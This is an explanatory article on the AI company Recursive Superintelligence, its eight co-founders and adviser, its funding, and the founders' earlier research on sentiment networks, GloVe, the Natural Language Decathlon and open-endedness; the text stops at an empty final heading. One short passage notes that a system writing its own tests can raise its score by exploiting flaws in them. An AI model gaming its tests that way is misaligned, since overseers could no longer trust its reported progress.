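# The founding team of Recursive Superintelligence

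## Who founded the company and who advises it

Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive for short, is an artificial intelligence (AI) company with offices in San Francisco and London. Its staff are building software that does AI research without human help, and they want it to work first on improving itself. The company kept quiet until 13 May 2026, when it announced $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It then had about 25 employees and no product on sale.

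Eight people founded Recursive Superintelligence. Richard Socher, a specialist in language processing and former chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, is the chief executive. The other seven are Tim Rocktäschel, Josh Tobin, Tim Shi, Jeff Clune, Caiming Xiong, Yuandong Tian and Alexey Dosovitskiy. Some news reports name Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, alongside the founders, but he is reportedly an adviser.

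### What the company is trying to build

Most current AI runs on neural networks, which are long calculations containing adjustable numbers called weights. A large network has billions of them. To train a network, a program feeds in some examples, compares the output with what the researchers wanted, and works out whether raising each weight slightly would increase or reduce the error. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, replacing each weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small number that sets the size of the shift, and moves on to the next batch. People still choose the network's layout, the data, the measure of error and the value of η. A good deal of AI research consists of improving those choices, and Recursive wants to automate that work.

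A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might follow, and training raises the probability of the piece that did follow. To produce text, a program picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Computer code is text too, so a language model can write programs, including programs that train language models. Socher drew on this when he summed up the company's case to the New York Times, saying "AI is code. And now, AI can code." The newspaper's launch story is also available in The Star as *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI*.

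An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, and the result of each action helps it choose the next. The actions might be clicks on a web page, commands that run code, or movements of a robot hand.

Researchers often improve agents by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, earns a reward for each attempt based on how well it went, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions from its better attempts. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives an example from finance. A data company hires an expert in cross-border leveraged buyouts (purchases of foreign companies, largely with borrowed money) to build a mock workplace with a room of documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI laboratories buy thousands of these workplaces for their agents to practise in.

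A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks that researchers use to compare systems. Scores on many benchmarks have risen fast under this kind of training. Amplify Partners, a backer of the company, argues in *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence* that agents trained this way can only answer the sorts of question people have already specified, and so cannot discover new knowledge. This overstates the limits of AI at the end of 2026, but it explains what the investors thought they were paying for. The founders' alternative draws on open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new things that can be learned from, with no fixed end point. According to GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm and a lead investor in Recursive, the planned system would find its own limitations, write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code.

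When a system writes the tests it has to pass, a change can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in a test without improving anything else. According to AI Engineer's conference profile *Richard Socher*, the value of the company's early experiments depends on ruling out such loopholes.

The company's name refers to recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each gain helps produce the next. For example, an engineer might save time by asking a language model to speed up a training program. This becomes recursive if the faster training produces a model that is better at finding the next improvement.

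People use the term much more loosely than that. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam points out that it can cover anything from AI making human researchers more productive to AI bootstrapping itself. Socher uses it strictly. According to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, which draws on an interview with the technology site TechCrunch, he considers asking one AI to improve another merely improvement. He reserves the full term for a system that automatically thinks of the idea, implements it and validates it, and that becomes aware of its own shortcomings along the way.

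The looser kind is already under way at the large laboratories. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* discusses a November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The study found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, as invertedpassion notes. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing had grown even faster. Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

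### From the first hints to the launch

Socher began talking about the company in January 2026, first at the DLD conference in Munich and a week later at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He told Axios that he had started it with the people behind the most exciting research in the area over the past decade, but declined to say much more. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* also cited a Bloomberg report that he was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of about $4 billion.

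The company had probably been incorporated by then. *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* (Pratty, 20 April 2026) dates the incorporation to four months earlier, about December 2025, and Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* places it in London. In May, The Times called the company six months old, perhaps counting from when the founders began working together, while The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI that improves* (2026) still called it four months old.

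The funding figures also changed between April and May, though less than it appears. The April reports, which all go back to the Financial Times, had GV leading a $500 million round with the chipmaker Nvidia taking part. Pratty gave the valuation as $4 billion. The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million just four months* specified that this was the pre-money valuation, meaning the company's value before the new investment, and reported that the round might reach $1 billion. It closed at $650 million. Adding that to $4 billion gives the $4.65 billion valuation in the launch announcement, so investors had not raised the pre-money valuation in the meantime. Greycroft, an American venture capital firm, co-led the round with GV, and the chipmaker AMD joined Nvidia among the other backers.

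Recursive Superintelligence has offices in London and San Francisco, and its co-founders come from both sides of the Atlantic. Pratty and Tech.eu call it London-based, while NDTV calls it a San Francisco startup. It is separate from the similarly spelled Ricursive Intelligence, which has a related goal and a valuation of about $4 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) identifies Ricursive's founders as the creators of a neural network that helps Alphabet design chips, and does not include any of Recursive's eight founders among them.

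GV describes the company's first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI itself before moving to medicine, batteries and fusion power. Socher told the Times that the technology the founders had in mind would take years. According to NDTV, he also insisted that consumer products would arrive within quarters. Both statements can be true if the early products need only part of the full system, but they imply very different dates for judging the company.

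In July, a few weeks after publishing its first results, Recursive signed a $410 million contract with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The contract equals about 63% of the money Recursive raised in May. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) describes a multi-year agreement to run the company's automated research system on Amazon's machines. The company has stayed small, with about 25 staff according to *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026). Socher's explanation was that "it's less about headcount and more about agent count". If those 25 include the eight founders, the founders make up nearly a third of the company and account for much of its human expertise.

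### The eight co-founders and Norvig

Most of the career details below come from Amplify Partners' post, which covers each founder in turn, and from The Next Web. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by another investor, South Park Commons, is an additional source on Tobin and Shi.

| Person | Role at Recursive | Last post before it | Field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richard Socher | Co-founder, chief executive | Founder and chief executive of You.com, a search company (he still holds the post) | Language processing |
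| Tim Rocktäschel | Co-founder | Principal scientist at Google DeepMind; professor at University College London | Open-endedness, simulated worlds |
| Josh Tobin | Co-founder, chief technology officer | Research lead for agent products at OpenAI | Robotics, agents |
| Tim Shi | Co-founder | Co-founder and chief technology officer of Cresta, which makes software for call centres | Reinforcement learning, agents that use computers |
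| Jeff Clune | Co-founder | Professor at the University of British Columbia | Open-endedness, evolutionary algorithms |
| Caiming Xiong | Co-founder | Head of applied research at Salesforce | Language processing |
| Yuandong Tian | Co-founder | Research scientist director at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory | Reinforcement learning, reasoning and efficiency in language models |
| Alexey Dosovitskiy | Co-founder | Google, at the time of his best-known paper (2020); the launch coverage gives no later post | Computer vision |
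| Peter Norvig | Adviser | Director of research at Google; fellow at Stanford University | General AI, teaching |

The investors and the launch coverage give a title other than co-founder for only two of the eight co-founders, Socher and Tobin. GV and Amazon both give Socher's in their announcements. Tobin's comes from Amplify Partners, which was likely to know it because it had also invested in his previous startup. The other six may well have titles too.

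Socher's website says he is currently chief executive of both Recursive and You.com, and managing partner of AIX Ventures, an investment firm. Running two technology companies at once is unusual, and it makes the other founders' day-to-day work at Recursive more important than the press coverage, which is mostly about Socher, suggests.

The table also differs from some newspaper descriptions of the team. The Times introduced Tobin, Clune and Shi as "all from OpenAI", but only Tobin came straight from there. Shi was an early employee who left to start Cresta and spent years building it, and Clune had moved on to his university post. Reporters tend to identify people by the most famous employer on their CV, which in this case makes the team look more like a group of OpenAI leavers than it is. Some of the team had also worked together at other companies. Xiong joined Socher's first company in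 2014 and followed him to Salesforce when it bought the business.

### Why the lists of founders disagree

The people who start a company agree among themselves who will be called a co-founder, and no law settles the question, so the best evidence is what they announced. Recursive's launch posts name the eight people in the table. GV, which co-led the investment and would have known who held founders' shares, names the same eight, as do Amplify Partners and The Next Web. The Times gives the number twice, in a photo caption about "eight founders" and in the story itself, which says Socher founded the company "with seven other researchers".

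SiliconANGLE, however, cites the Times for an initial team of Socher "and six other staffers", or seven people in total. The reprint of the Times story in The Star doesn't contain that figure. SiliconANGLE published on the day of the launch and may have used an earlier version of the story. A simpler possibility is that its writer took "seven co-founders" to include Socher and subtracted him to get six others. Either way, the figure is second-hand and the original contradicts it.

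South Park Commons lists only two founders, Tobin and Shi. It is a community for people working out what to do next, with an investment fund attached, and its page probably covers only the founders who came through the community. The biographies on the page are also out of date. They still describe Tobin as working at OpenAI and Shi at Cresta, which helps establish where the two last worked but makes the page less trustworthy as a list of founders.

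The April news reports name a different pair. Pratty wrote that Rocktäschel and Socher founded the company, and listed Tobin, Clune and Shi among the staff of about 20. Recursive had not yet announced anything, so reporters relied on what the Financial Times had learned. On launch day, Tech.eu still used the same two names, but wrote that the co-founders "include" them. The Next Web lists all eight in the body of its article but mentions only Socher and Tian in the summary at the top. A reader who saw only one of these short versions would get the wrong idea of the team, though only Pratty's wording and the South Park Commons page imply that the list is complete.

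Recursive's website describes the co-founders as a group, listing the laboratories they led and the companies they started. It then lists the achievements of "our team", which has more than 25 people, and readers could easily attribute these to the founders alone.

### Norvig's role

Norvig's role is the hardest to establish because the sources describe it differently. NDTV lists him first among the people who have joined Socher, ahead of Shi and Rocktäschel, but does not distinguish founders from others. The Times, after describing the founders, reported that the company "has also hired" him. The Next Web lists the eight, then adds that he "serves as an adviser". GV's announcement does not mention him, which would be strange if someone so well known were a founder.

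The word "adviser" therefore rests on one article, which contains at least one mistake. It says the company is aiming for the capabilities of "50,000 doctors" where GV says PhDs, apparently a translation error. But the description fits the other evidence. It is consistent with the Times, since a company can hire an adviser. Norvig's own list of jobs, newest first, begins with two he gives as current, a fellowship at Stanford since 2021 and a post at Google since 2001. Recursive does not appear above them. Someone with two continuing positions elsewhere is much more likely to be advising the company than running part of it. Nobody has made public how many hours he gives it or what he advises on.

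### Founding members

Startups often call their earliest employees "founding engineers" or "founding members" to recognize the risk they took by joining early, but these titles do not make them co-founders. Several of Recursive's staff call themselves founding members. Amplify Partners writes that Dominik Schmidt, formerly of Rocktäschel's laboratory in London, has joined "the founding team", but does not include him among the eight founders it counts in the same post.

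The founding members most important to the company's scientific reputation are Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and Cong Lu, who all worked in Clune's research group. With Clune and Robert Lange, they wrote the 2025 paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and tests whether each change helped. It is one of the best-known experiments in self-improving AI. GV reports that four of Recursive's employees wrote the paper "alongside Jeff Clune", but Amplify Partners names only three who joined the company. Since the paper has five authors, either Lange has also joined or GV counted Clune among the four. Either way, at least four of the five now work at Recursive, and only one of them is a co-founder.

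## Richard Socher and Caiming Xiong's experiments in language processing

Socher and Xiong spent most of the 2010s on natural language processing. Almost all of their methods are now obsolete because large language models do the same jobs better. But Socher presents Recursive as the next step in this line of research, and the company's investors credit him and Xiong with inventing prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions for a language model.

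Socher's best-known early paper was about images. He was the third of six authors on the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that became the standard test for image recognition. Jia Deng was the first author and Fei-Fei Li led the project. Socher had no part in the neural network that made ImageNet famous by winning its annual contest in 2012. His biography on the World Economic Forum's website calls him the third most cited researcher in language processing, with over 240,000 citations. The biography doesn't mention ImageNet, but the total probably includes citations of that paper.

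Socher's approach to language also came from research on images. In an interview with Thought Economics, he recalled that Stanford's doctoral students wrote beautiful papers about statistical models but spent most of their programming time designing features. A feature is a property of the text that a researcher chooses to measure and feed into the model, such as whether a film review contains the word "boring". Andrew Ng and a few others were starting to train neural networks that worked out their own features from images, and Socher wanted to do the same with text. By the end of his doctorate, *Recursive deep learning for natural language processing and computer vision* (Socher, 2014) reported leading results on several language tasks with few or no hand-designed features.

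### Networks shaped like sentences

Many language programs of the time treated a sentence as a bag of words, counting the words and ignoring their order. That works fairly well on a long review, which will probably contain a few words like "awesome", but it fails on a phrase like "not very good".

Socher's networks combined words in the order that the grammar suggests. A separate program, the parser, first splits the sentence into nested pairs. In "not very good", "very" pairs with "good", and "not" then pairs with the result. Each word has a vector, which is a list of d numbers. If a, b and c are the vectors for the three words, the network computes a vector for "very good" as

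p₁ = tanh(W[b; c])

Here [b; c] is the two vectors laid end to end, W is a table of weights that turns those 2d numbers back into d numbers, and tanh squeezes each into the range from −1 to 1. Since p₁ is as long as a word's vector, the network can treat the phrase like a word and repeat the calculation with the same weights to get the vector for the whole phrase, p₂ = tanh(W[a; p₁]). A small classifier can turn any of these vectors into a label such as "somewhat negative".

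In Socher's early papers, "recursive" means only that the network applies one calculation to its own output, working up the tree. *Parsing Natural Scenes and Natural Language with Recursive Neural Networks*, published in 2011 by Socher, Lin and colleagues, applied the idea to photographs as well, since the regions of a scene also nest inside one another. The term does not refer to self-improvement. Training changes the weights, as in any neural network, but the network cannot change its own design.

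The tree matters because a phrase can attach to different parts of a sentence. In a talk from his doctoral years, Socher compared "eating spaghetti with a spoon" and "eating spaghetti with some pesto." The phrase "with a spoon" describes the way of eating, while "with some pesto" describes the dish.

The best-known test of these networks appeared in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013). For several years, no program had sorted single sentences from film reviews into positive and negative with more than 80% accuracy. The paper attributed this partly to the data. Earlier collections had one label per sentence, which gave a network little chance to learn which word had changed the meaning. The researchers took 11,855 sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, split them into 215,154 phrases with a parser,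 and paid three people to rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive.

They also changed the network. In the formula above, W only adds up the numbers in the two vectors, with a different weight for each, so one word cannot directly reverse the effect of another. The new version computes the i-th number in the phrase's vector as

tanh(xᵀV⁽ⁱ⁾x + W⁽ⁱ⁾x), where x = [b; c]

W⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th row of W. The extra term multiplies the numbers in x in pairs, weights each product by an entry in a learned table V⁽ⁱ⁾, and adds up the results. This allows a number in the vector for "not" to turn a positive contribution from "good" into a negative one.

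The new network reached 85.4%, an improvement of 5.4 points, but the new data probably contributed more to that gain than the network did. An older method that counted pairs of neighbouring words reached 83.1% when the researchers trained it on the new collection. On that comparison, the network accounts for 2.3 points of the improvement.

The network's advantage was larger on sentences where word order matters most. Given 21 positive sentences and their negated versions, it correctly registered the change from positive to negative in 15 cases, compared with four for the word-pair method. The researchers also picked out 131 sentences of the form "X but Y" in which the two halves differed in sentiment. To get a sentence right, a method had to correctly label both halves and the part of the tree that joins them. The network did this for 41% of the sentences, and the word-pair method for 27%.

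Other networks soon overtook it. It scored 45.7% on the harder task of sorting sentences into five classes, while *Stanford Sentiment Treebank 5 results collected* lists four methods from 2014 that scored between 48.0% and 49.8%. Two of them were convolutional networks, which slide a small window along the sentence and need no parser. Researchers later moved to transformers, which also work without a parser and let each word's vector draw directly on every other word's. The collection of labelled sentences remained in use much longer than the network. The Association for Computational Linguistics later gave Socher and colleagues its 10-Year Test of Time award for the paper.

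### GloVe word vectors

The 2013 network started with a vector of random numbers for each word and had to learn what words meant from film reviews alone. Starting from vectors that already contain information from a much larger body of text works better. In 2014, Jeffrey Pennington, Socher and Christopher Manning, Socher's doctoral adviser, published a method for making such vectors called GloVe, short for "global vectors". The Stanford NLP Group still offers GloVe vectors for download, including a set for 2.2 million words made from 840 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) of web text.

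GloVe begins with a table of counts. It has a row and a column for every word, and the entry Xᵢⱼ records how often word j appears near word i. Words with similar meanings have similar rows, because they keep similar company. But a table for 400,000 words has 160 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. GloVe compresses it by looking for short vectors that can reproduce the logarithms of the counts. Training minimizes

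J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ)(wᵢ·w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

- wᵢ is the vector for word i, and w̃ⱼ is a second vector for word j, which GloVe uses when j is the neighbour. The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products.
- bᵢ and b̃ⱼ are single numbers that allow for how common each word is overall.
- f sets how much each pair matters. It equals (x/100)^(3/4) for counts x below 100 and 1 for anything higher. Rare pairs, whose counts are largely chance, therefore have little influence, and very common pairs cannot swamp the rest.

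This is a weighted least-squares problem, meaning that each squared error counts in proportion to its weight.

For example, suppose "solid" appears 80 times near "ice" and 8 times near "steam" (these numbers are invented). The logarithms are 4.38 and 2.08. Suppose that partway through training the vectors are (2, 1) for "ice", (0.4, 0.8) for "steam" and (1.5, 0.5) for "solid" as a neighbour, and that the b terms add up to 0.5 in both cases. For "ice" the formula gives 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.0, which is 0.38 too low. For "steam" it gives 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is 0.58 too low. The weights are f(80) = 0.85 and f(8) = 0.15, so the contributions to J are 0.85 × 0.38² ≈ 0.12 and 0.15 × 0.58² ≈ 0.05. The error for "steam" is larger but adds less to J, because "solid" appeared near "steam" only eight times.

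Once the vectors fit both counts exactly, subtracting one equation from the other gives (w_ice − w_steam)·w̃_solid = 4.38 − 2.08 = 2.30, which is the logarithm of 10, because "solid" is ten times as common near "ice" as near "steam". The difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" therefore encodes this ratio, which is why arithmetic on the vectors can solve analogies. To complete "Paris is to France as Rome is to …", a program subtracts the vector for "Paris" from the vector for "France", adds the vector for "Rome", and finds the word with the nearest vector. GloVe got 75% of a standard set of these analogies right, the best result at the time.

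Socher's biography credits him with inventing the most widely used word vectors and contextual vectors. The claim about word vectors leaves out Pennington, GloVe's first author, and word2vec, a similar method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google had published a year earlier. GloVe gives "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money. In 2017 Bryan McCann, James Bradbury, Xiong and Socher introduced CoVe, which takes vectors from inside a translation network, where they depend on the surrounding words. CoVe was an early and useful step. But the claim about contextual vectors is weaker than the one about word vectors, because Google's BERT, a transformer from 2018, soon became far more widely used than CoVe.

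### The Natural Language Decathlon

Xiong and Socher continued to work together at Salesforce. The computer science bibliography dblp lists joint papers as late as 2021, on subjects including video and proteins. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018), released that June, is the joint paper that matters most to Recursive's story. It describes an attempt to make a single network do ten language tasks. Xiong was the third author and Socher the fourth.

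At the time, researchers usually built a separate network for each task. As McCann explained in VentureBeat's *Salesforce develops natural language processing model that performs 10 tasks at once*, a model that worked for translation might do badly at sentiment or summarization. The Salesforce group rewrote ten existing datasets so that every example consisted of a text, a question about it and an answer. For translation, the text is an English sentence, the question asks for its German translation, and the answer is that translation. For sentiment, the text is a film review and the question asks whether it is positive or negative. No part of the network was reserved for a particular task, so the question alone determined which task it performed.

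The network first compares every word in the question with every word in the text and updates each word's vector with information from the most relevant words on the other side. Xiong had helped develop this technique, coattention, for earlier question-answering systems. The network then writes its answer one word at a time. Each word can come from three places, and its probability is

p(w) = γ·p_v(w) + (1 − γ)[λ·p_c(w) + (1 − λ)·p_q(w)]

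where p_v is the probability of picking word w from a fixed vocabulary, p_c of copying it from the text, and p_q of copying it from the question. The network computes γ and λ, which lie between 0 and 1, afresh for every word. Take a hostile film review. If γ and λ are both 0.1, p_q for "negative" is 0.9, and the word is unlikely to come from anywhere else, its probability is about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

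An earlier version of the network could not copy words from the question. It scored 34.7% on inference, one of the ten tasks, in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about the same. The researchers realized that the three possible answers were in the question, so they added the p_q term to let the network copy them, and the score rose to 72.8%.

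McCann and colleagues then compared ten copies of the network, each trained on one task, with a single copy trained on all ten tasks. The scores run from 0 to 100, but they measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Task | Trained on this task alone | Trained on all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions about Wikipedia articles | 75.5 | 70.8 |
| Translating English into German | 25.5 | 16.1 |
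| Summarizing news stories | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Inference between two sentences | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.1 | 86.2 |
| Working out who did what to whom | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Extracting kinds of relation absent from the training data | 15.6 | 28.0 |
| Tracking a customer's wishes in a restaurant booking | 84.4 | 80.6 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 72.6 | 62.0 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 52.4 | 48.8 |

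Joint training clearly helped with one task, relation extraction. The test questions cover relations that were absent from the training data, and training on nine other kinds of question seems to have made the network better at handling unfamiliar ones. Joint training hurt translation and database queries most. Translation is unusual because the answer consists of German words that appear in neither the text nor the question, so copying helps little. The drop in the pronoun task means very little because it amounts to three sentences out of 82.

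McCann and colleagues wrote that the joint network did nearly as well as the separate ones, or better, on each task. That is too generous, because its translation score was more than a third lower. They also gave no total for the ten separate networks, arguing that it was not well defined. Socher (2019) did add up the scores in a Stanford lecture, also titled *The Natural Language Decathlon*, and got 586.1 for the separate networks and 562.7 for the joint one. By then, after adding CoVe vectors, changing the order of training and showing the network more translation examples, the group had nearly closed the gap, with totals of 618.2 and 616.8. But the totals were this close only because the joint network was far ahead on relation extraction, with 47.0 against 27.0. On the other nine tasks together, it was still about 21 points behind, down from about 36.

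Without further training, the network correctly classified about 81% of product reviews from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp as positive or negative. Its accuracy dropped only slightly when the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry", because it could copy the new words from the question as it had the old ones.

The group submitted the paper to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and the reviewers rejected it. Socher told Thought Economics that they found the paper overcrowded and thought it was silly to try to unify the field. The rejection is public because ICLR publishes its reviews. The reviewers were wrong about unification, which is now how nearly everyone works. Their complaint about overcrowding is easier to understand, since the paper introduced a benchmark, a complicated new network and a training schedule.

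The network was obsolete within about a year. *Unifying Question Answering, Text Classification, and Regression* (2019), from the same Salesforce group, kept the idea of putting different tasks into one format but replaced the group's own design with BERT. The group added the possible answers to the input so that BERT could select one.

### The claim to have invented prompt engineering

Amplify Partners writes that Socher is "widely credited for inventing prompt engineering", and that Xiong "authored a paper that invented prompt engineering back in 2018". Both statements refer to the Decathlon. Socher's own biography makes the same claim.

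A prompt engineer writes an instruction for a model, looks at the output and rewrites the instruction until the output improves, without changing the model's weights. The Decathlon let a user tell one network what to do in plain English, and a different question produced a different kind of answer. But the network had learned most of its tasks from thousands of labelled examples that already contained those questions. The closest the researchers came to looking for better wordings was swapping the labels in the sentiment question. They had to train the network further to pick out names in a text, which was a new task for it.

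OpenAI's papers on its GPT language models are a good check on how much influence the work had. The first came out in June 2018, a few days before the Decathlon, so it could not have cited the later work. It also has a small rival claim to the use of prompts. To test their model on film reviews without training it for the task, the OpenAI researchers added a one-word prompt, "very", to the end of each review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next.

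In 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, cited the Decathlon as an example of how ordinary language can specify a task along with its input and output. It also argued that a large enough language model could learn these tasks from ordinary web pages, without labelled examples. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news story and let the model continue. Without that hint, the summaries' scores fell by 6.4 points. This is much closer to what people now mean by prompting, because the model had not been trained for the task and the added words made a measurable difference. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 describes the Decathlon as the first formal treatment of giving natural-language instructions to a model trained on labelled examples for many tasks, and GPT-2 as having used such instructions with a language model.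 So Socher is right that OpenAI's researchers noticed the Decathlon paper.

Other researchers had also turned language tasks into questions before 2018. The Decathlon took its datasets for relation extraction and for working out who did what to whom from two other groups, which had already written them as questions. Socher traces the idea to *Ask Me Anything*, a 2016 paper on which he was the last author. The investors' version leaves out McCann and Nitish Shirish Keskar, the Decathlon's first two authors, perhaps because neither is a founder of Recursive. It would be fairer to say that four people at Salesforce showed early on that a single network could take its instructions in plain language, and that OpenAI turned this into something like modern prompting.

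### Automating one layer of design after another

Socher describes all of this work as a single project to remove people from the design of AI. He told Thought Economics that neural networks first replaced hand-designed features. Researchers then spent their time designing a different network for each task, which he calls "graduate student descent", a joke on gradient descent, the usual method of training. The Decathlon was meant to end that by using one network for everything. Now that everyone has one model, he says, people spend their time on prompts and on the many manual decisions behind each new version. Recursive is meant to automate that work too, and he thinks it may be the last layer of human work to remove.

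This career pattern was at least partly visible by 2019, although people raising money often find such patterns only in hindsight. A slide in Socher's 2019 lecture shows feature engineering giving way to architecture engineering for single tasks, and then to a single multitask model, marked "TBD". Automating research appears as the next step in his more recent talks. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) introduced it with an old joke from machine translation, "Whenever I fire a linguist, my accuracy goes up", and suggested that AI engineers would become managers of AI researchers.

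Socher was right about the field's direction earlier than most, but he was less reliable about how it would get there. On another slide in the 2019 lecture, he asked whether a single unsupervised task, one that needs no labelled answers, could "solve it all", and answered "No". The GPT models went on to learn translation, summarization and much else mainly by predicting the next word, which is an unsupervised task. He was partly right, since developers now add a good deal of training with human feedback and other rewards. But the single model he had hoped for came from scaling up next-word prediction, while his own group had focused on collecting labelled tasks and designing a clever network.

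His account also gives a reason to doubt that research will be the last layer. Each time a learned method replaced manual work, people found new things to design at a higher level. They became more productive, but the resulting systems still could not carry on without them.

Research may also be harder to automate than the earlier layers were. A network can learn its own features because every training example comes with a measure of error, and calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. But to repair the Decathlon network, someone had to notice that one of its ten scores had collapsed, work out that the answers were in a place the network could not copy from, and think of adding a term to the formula. Recursive wants its software to do this kind of work. Socher and Xiong have years of experience with it, but in all of their language experiments it was people, not software,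 who did it.

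## Tim Rocktäschel's experiments in open-ended learning

Tim Rocktäschel works on automating the decision about what a program should try next. In Socher and Xiong's experiments, people still made that decision. He and his colleagues have built software that designs mazes for an agent to practise in, rewrites a language model's instructions, and turns a picture into a playable world.

He also started in language processing. According to an old University of Oxford staff profile, *Tim Rocktäschel*, he graduated from the Humboldt University of Berlin in 2012 and earned his doctorate at University College London (UCL) under Sebastian Riedel, in a group that worked on machine reading. He interned at DeepMind in the summer of 2015 and later moved into reinforcement learning as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford.

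According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Rocktäschel joined the London office of Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in August 2018 and managed its reinforcement learning team from September 2021. In May 2022 he moved to Google DeepMind to lead the Open-Endedness team, and he became a director there in November 2024. Imperial College London's *I-X Seminar* also lists him as a professor at UCL, where he runs the DARK (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge) laboratory. London Tech Week's *Tim Rocktaschel* describes the DeepMind job as past and the UCL one as current, so Rocktäschel probably has a second post, as Socher does.

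His team's research at DeepMind fell roughly into the three areas he set out in the University of Cambridge talk *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*. These were agents that set their own goals, language models that improve themselves, and world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to actions and can therefore serve as simulators. In the abstract of his IMOL 2025 workshop talk, he credits Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, now his co-founder, with pioneering open-ended learning. The team continues without him, and Air Street Press names Roberta Raileanu as one of the people leading its work in 2026.

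Two of Rocktäschel's best-known papers are about other subjects. A 2020 paper, with Patrick Lewis as first author, introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. A 2024 paper tested debate, in which two language models argue for different answers in front of a judge who has less information. Judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from only one model. Rocktäschel was one of twelve authors on the first paper and one of ten on the second. He was neither first nor last author on either, so he probably advised on them rather than led them.

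### Novelty and learnability

Researchers had used the word "open-ended" for decades without agreeing on what it meant. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed a formal definition. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Rocktäschel was listed last, the position usually given to the group's leader.

They define a system as open-ended, for a particular observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The things could be scientific papers, aircraft designs or strategies for a game. The observer keeps a statistical model of the system, updates it after each output and uses it to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are

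- novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]
- learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that, however much the observer has seen, some later output will be even harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more outputs always makes later ones easier to predict.

A productive research laboratory meets the definition of open-endedness when the observer is a student at another laboratory. Suppose the student has read the laboratory's first five papers and tries to predict later ones, with errors of 2 for paper 6, 5 for paper 10 and 9 for paper 20 (these numbers are invented). The errors grow, so the work is novel. If the student then reads papers 6 to 9, the error for paper 10 falls from 5 to 2, so the work is also learnable.

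A television showing random noise is not open-ended because it lacks novelty. The observer soon learns how often each shade of grey appears, and after that every future frame is equally hard to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch is a surprise, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The television then fails on learnability, because more watching does not reduce the observer's error.

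The definition is easier to satisfy than these examples suggest. Suppose a counter moves one step left or right with each coin toss. After t tosses, the best guess for its position after T tosses is its current position, and the average squared error is T − t. That error grows with T and shrinks as t rises, so the counter passes both tests, although nobody would learn anything from watching it. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide what to measure, and an observer who scored only the direction of each step would reject the counter. Much of the difficulty is therefore in choosing the measure, and a company that wants its software to do research unaided will have to automate that choice too.

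Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is open-ended for expert players, who could study its strategies and improve while it went on finding better ones. An average player would eventually stop learning from it. Artificial systems also tend to stop producing new behavior. AdA, a DeepMind agent that Rocktäschel helped develop, trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month.

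### Why "essential"

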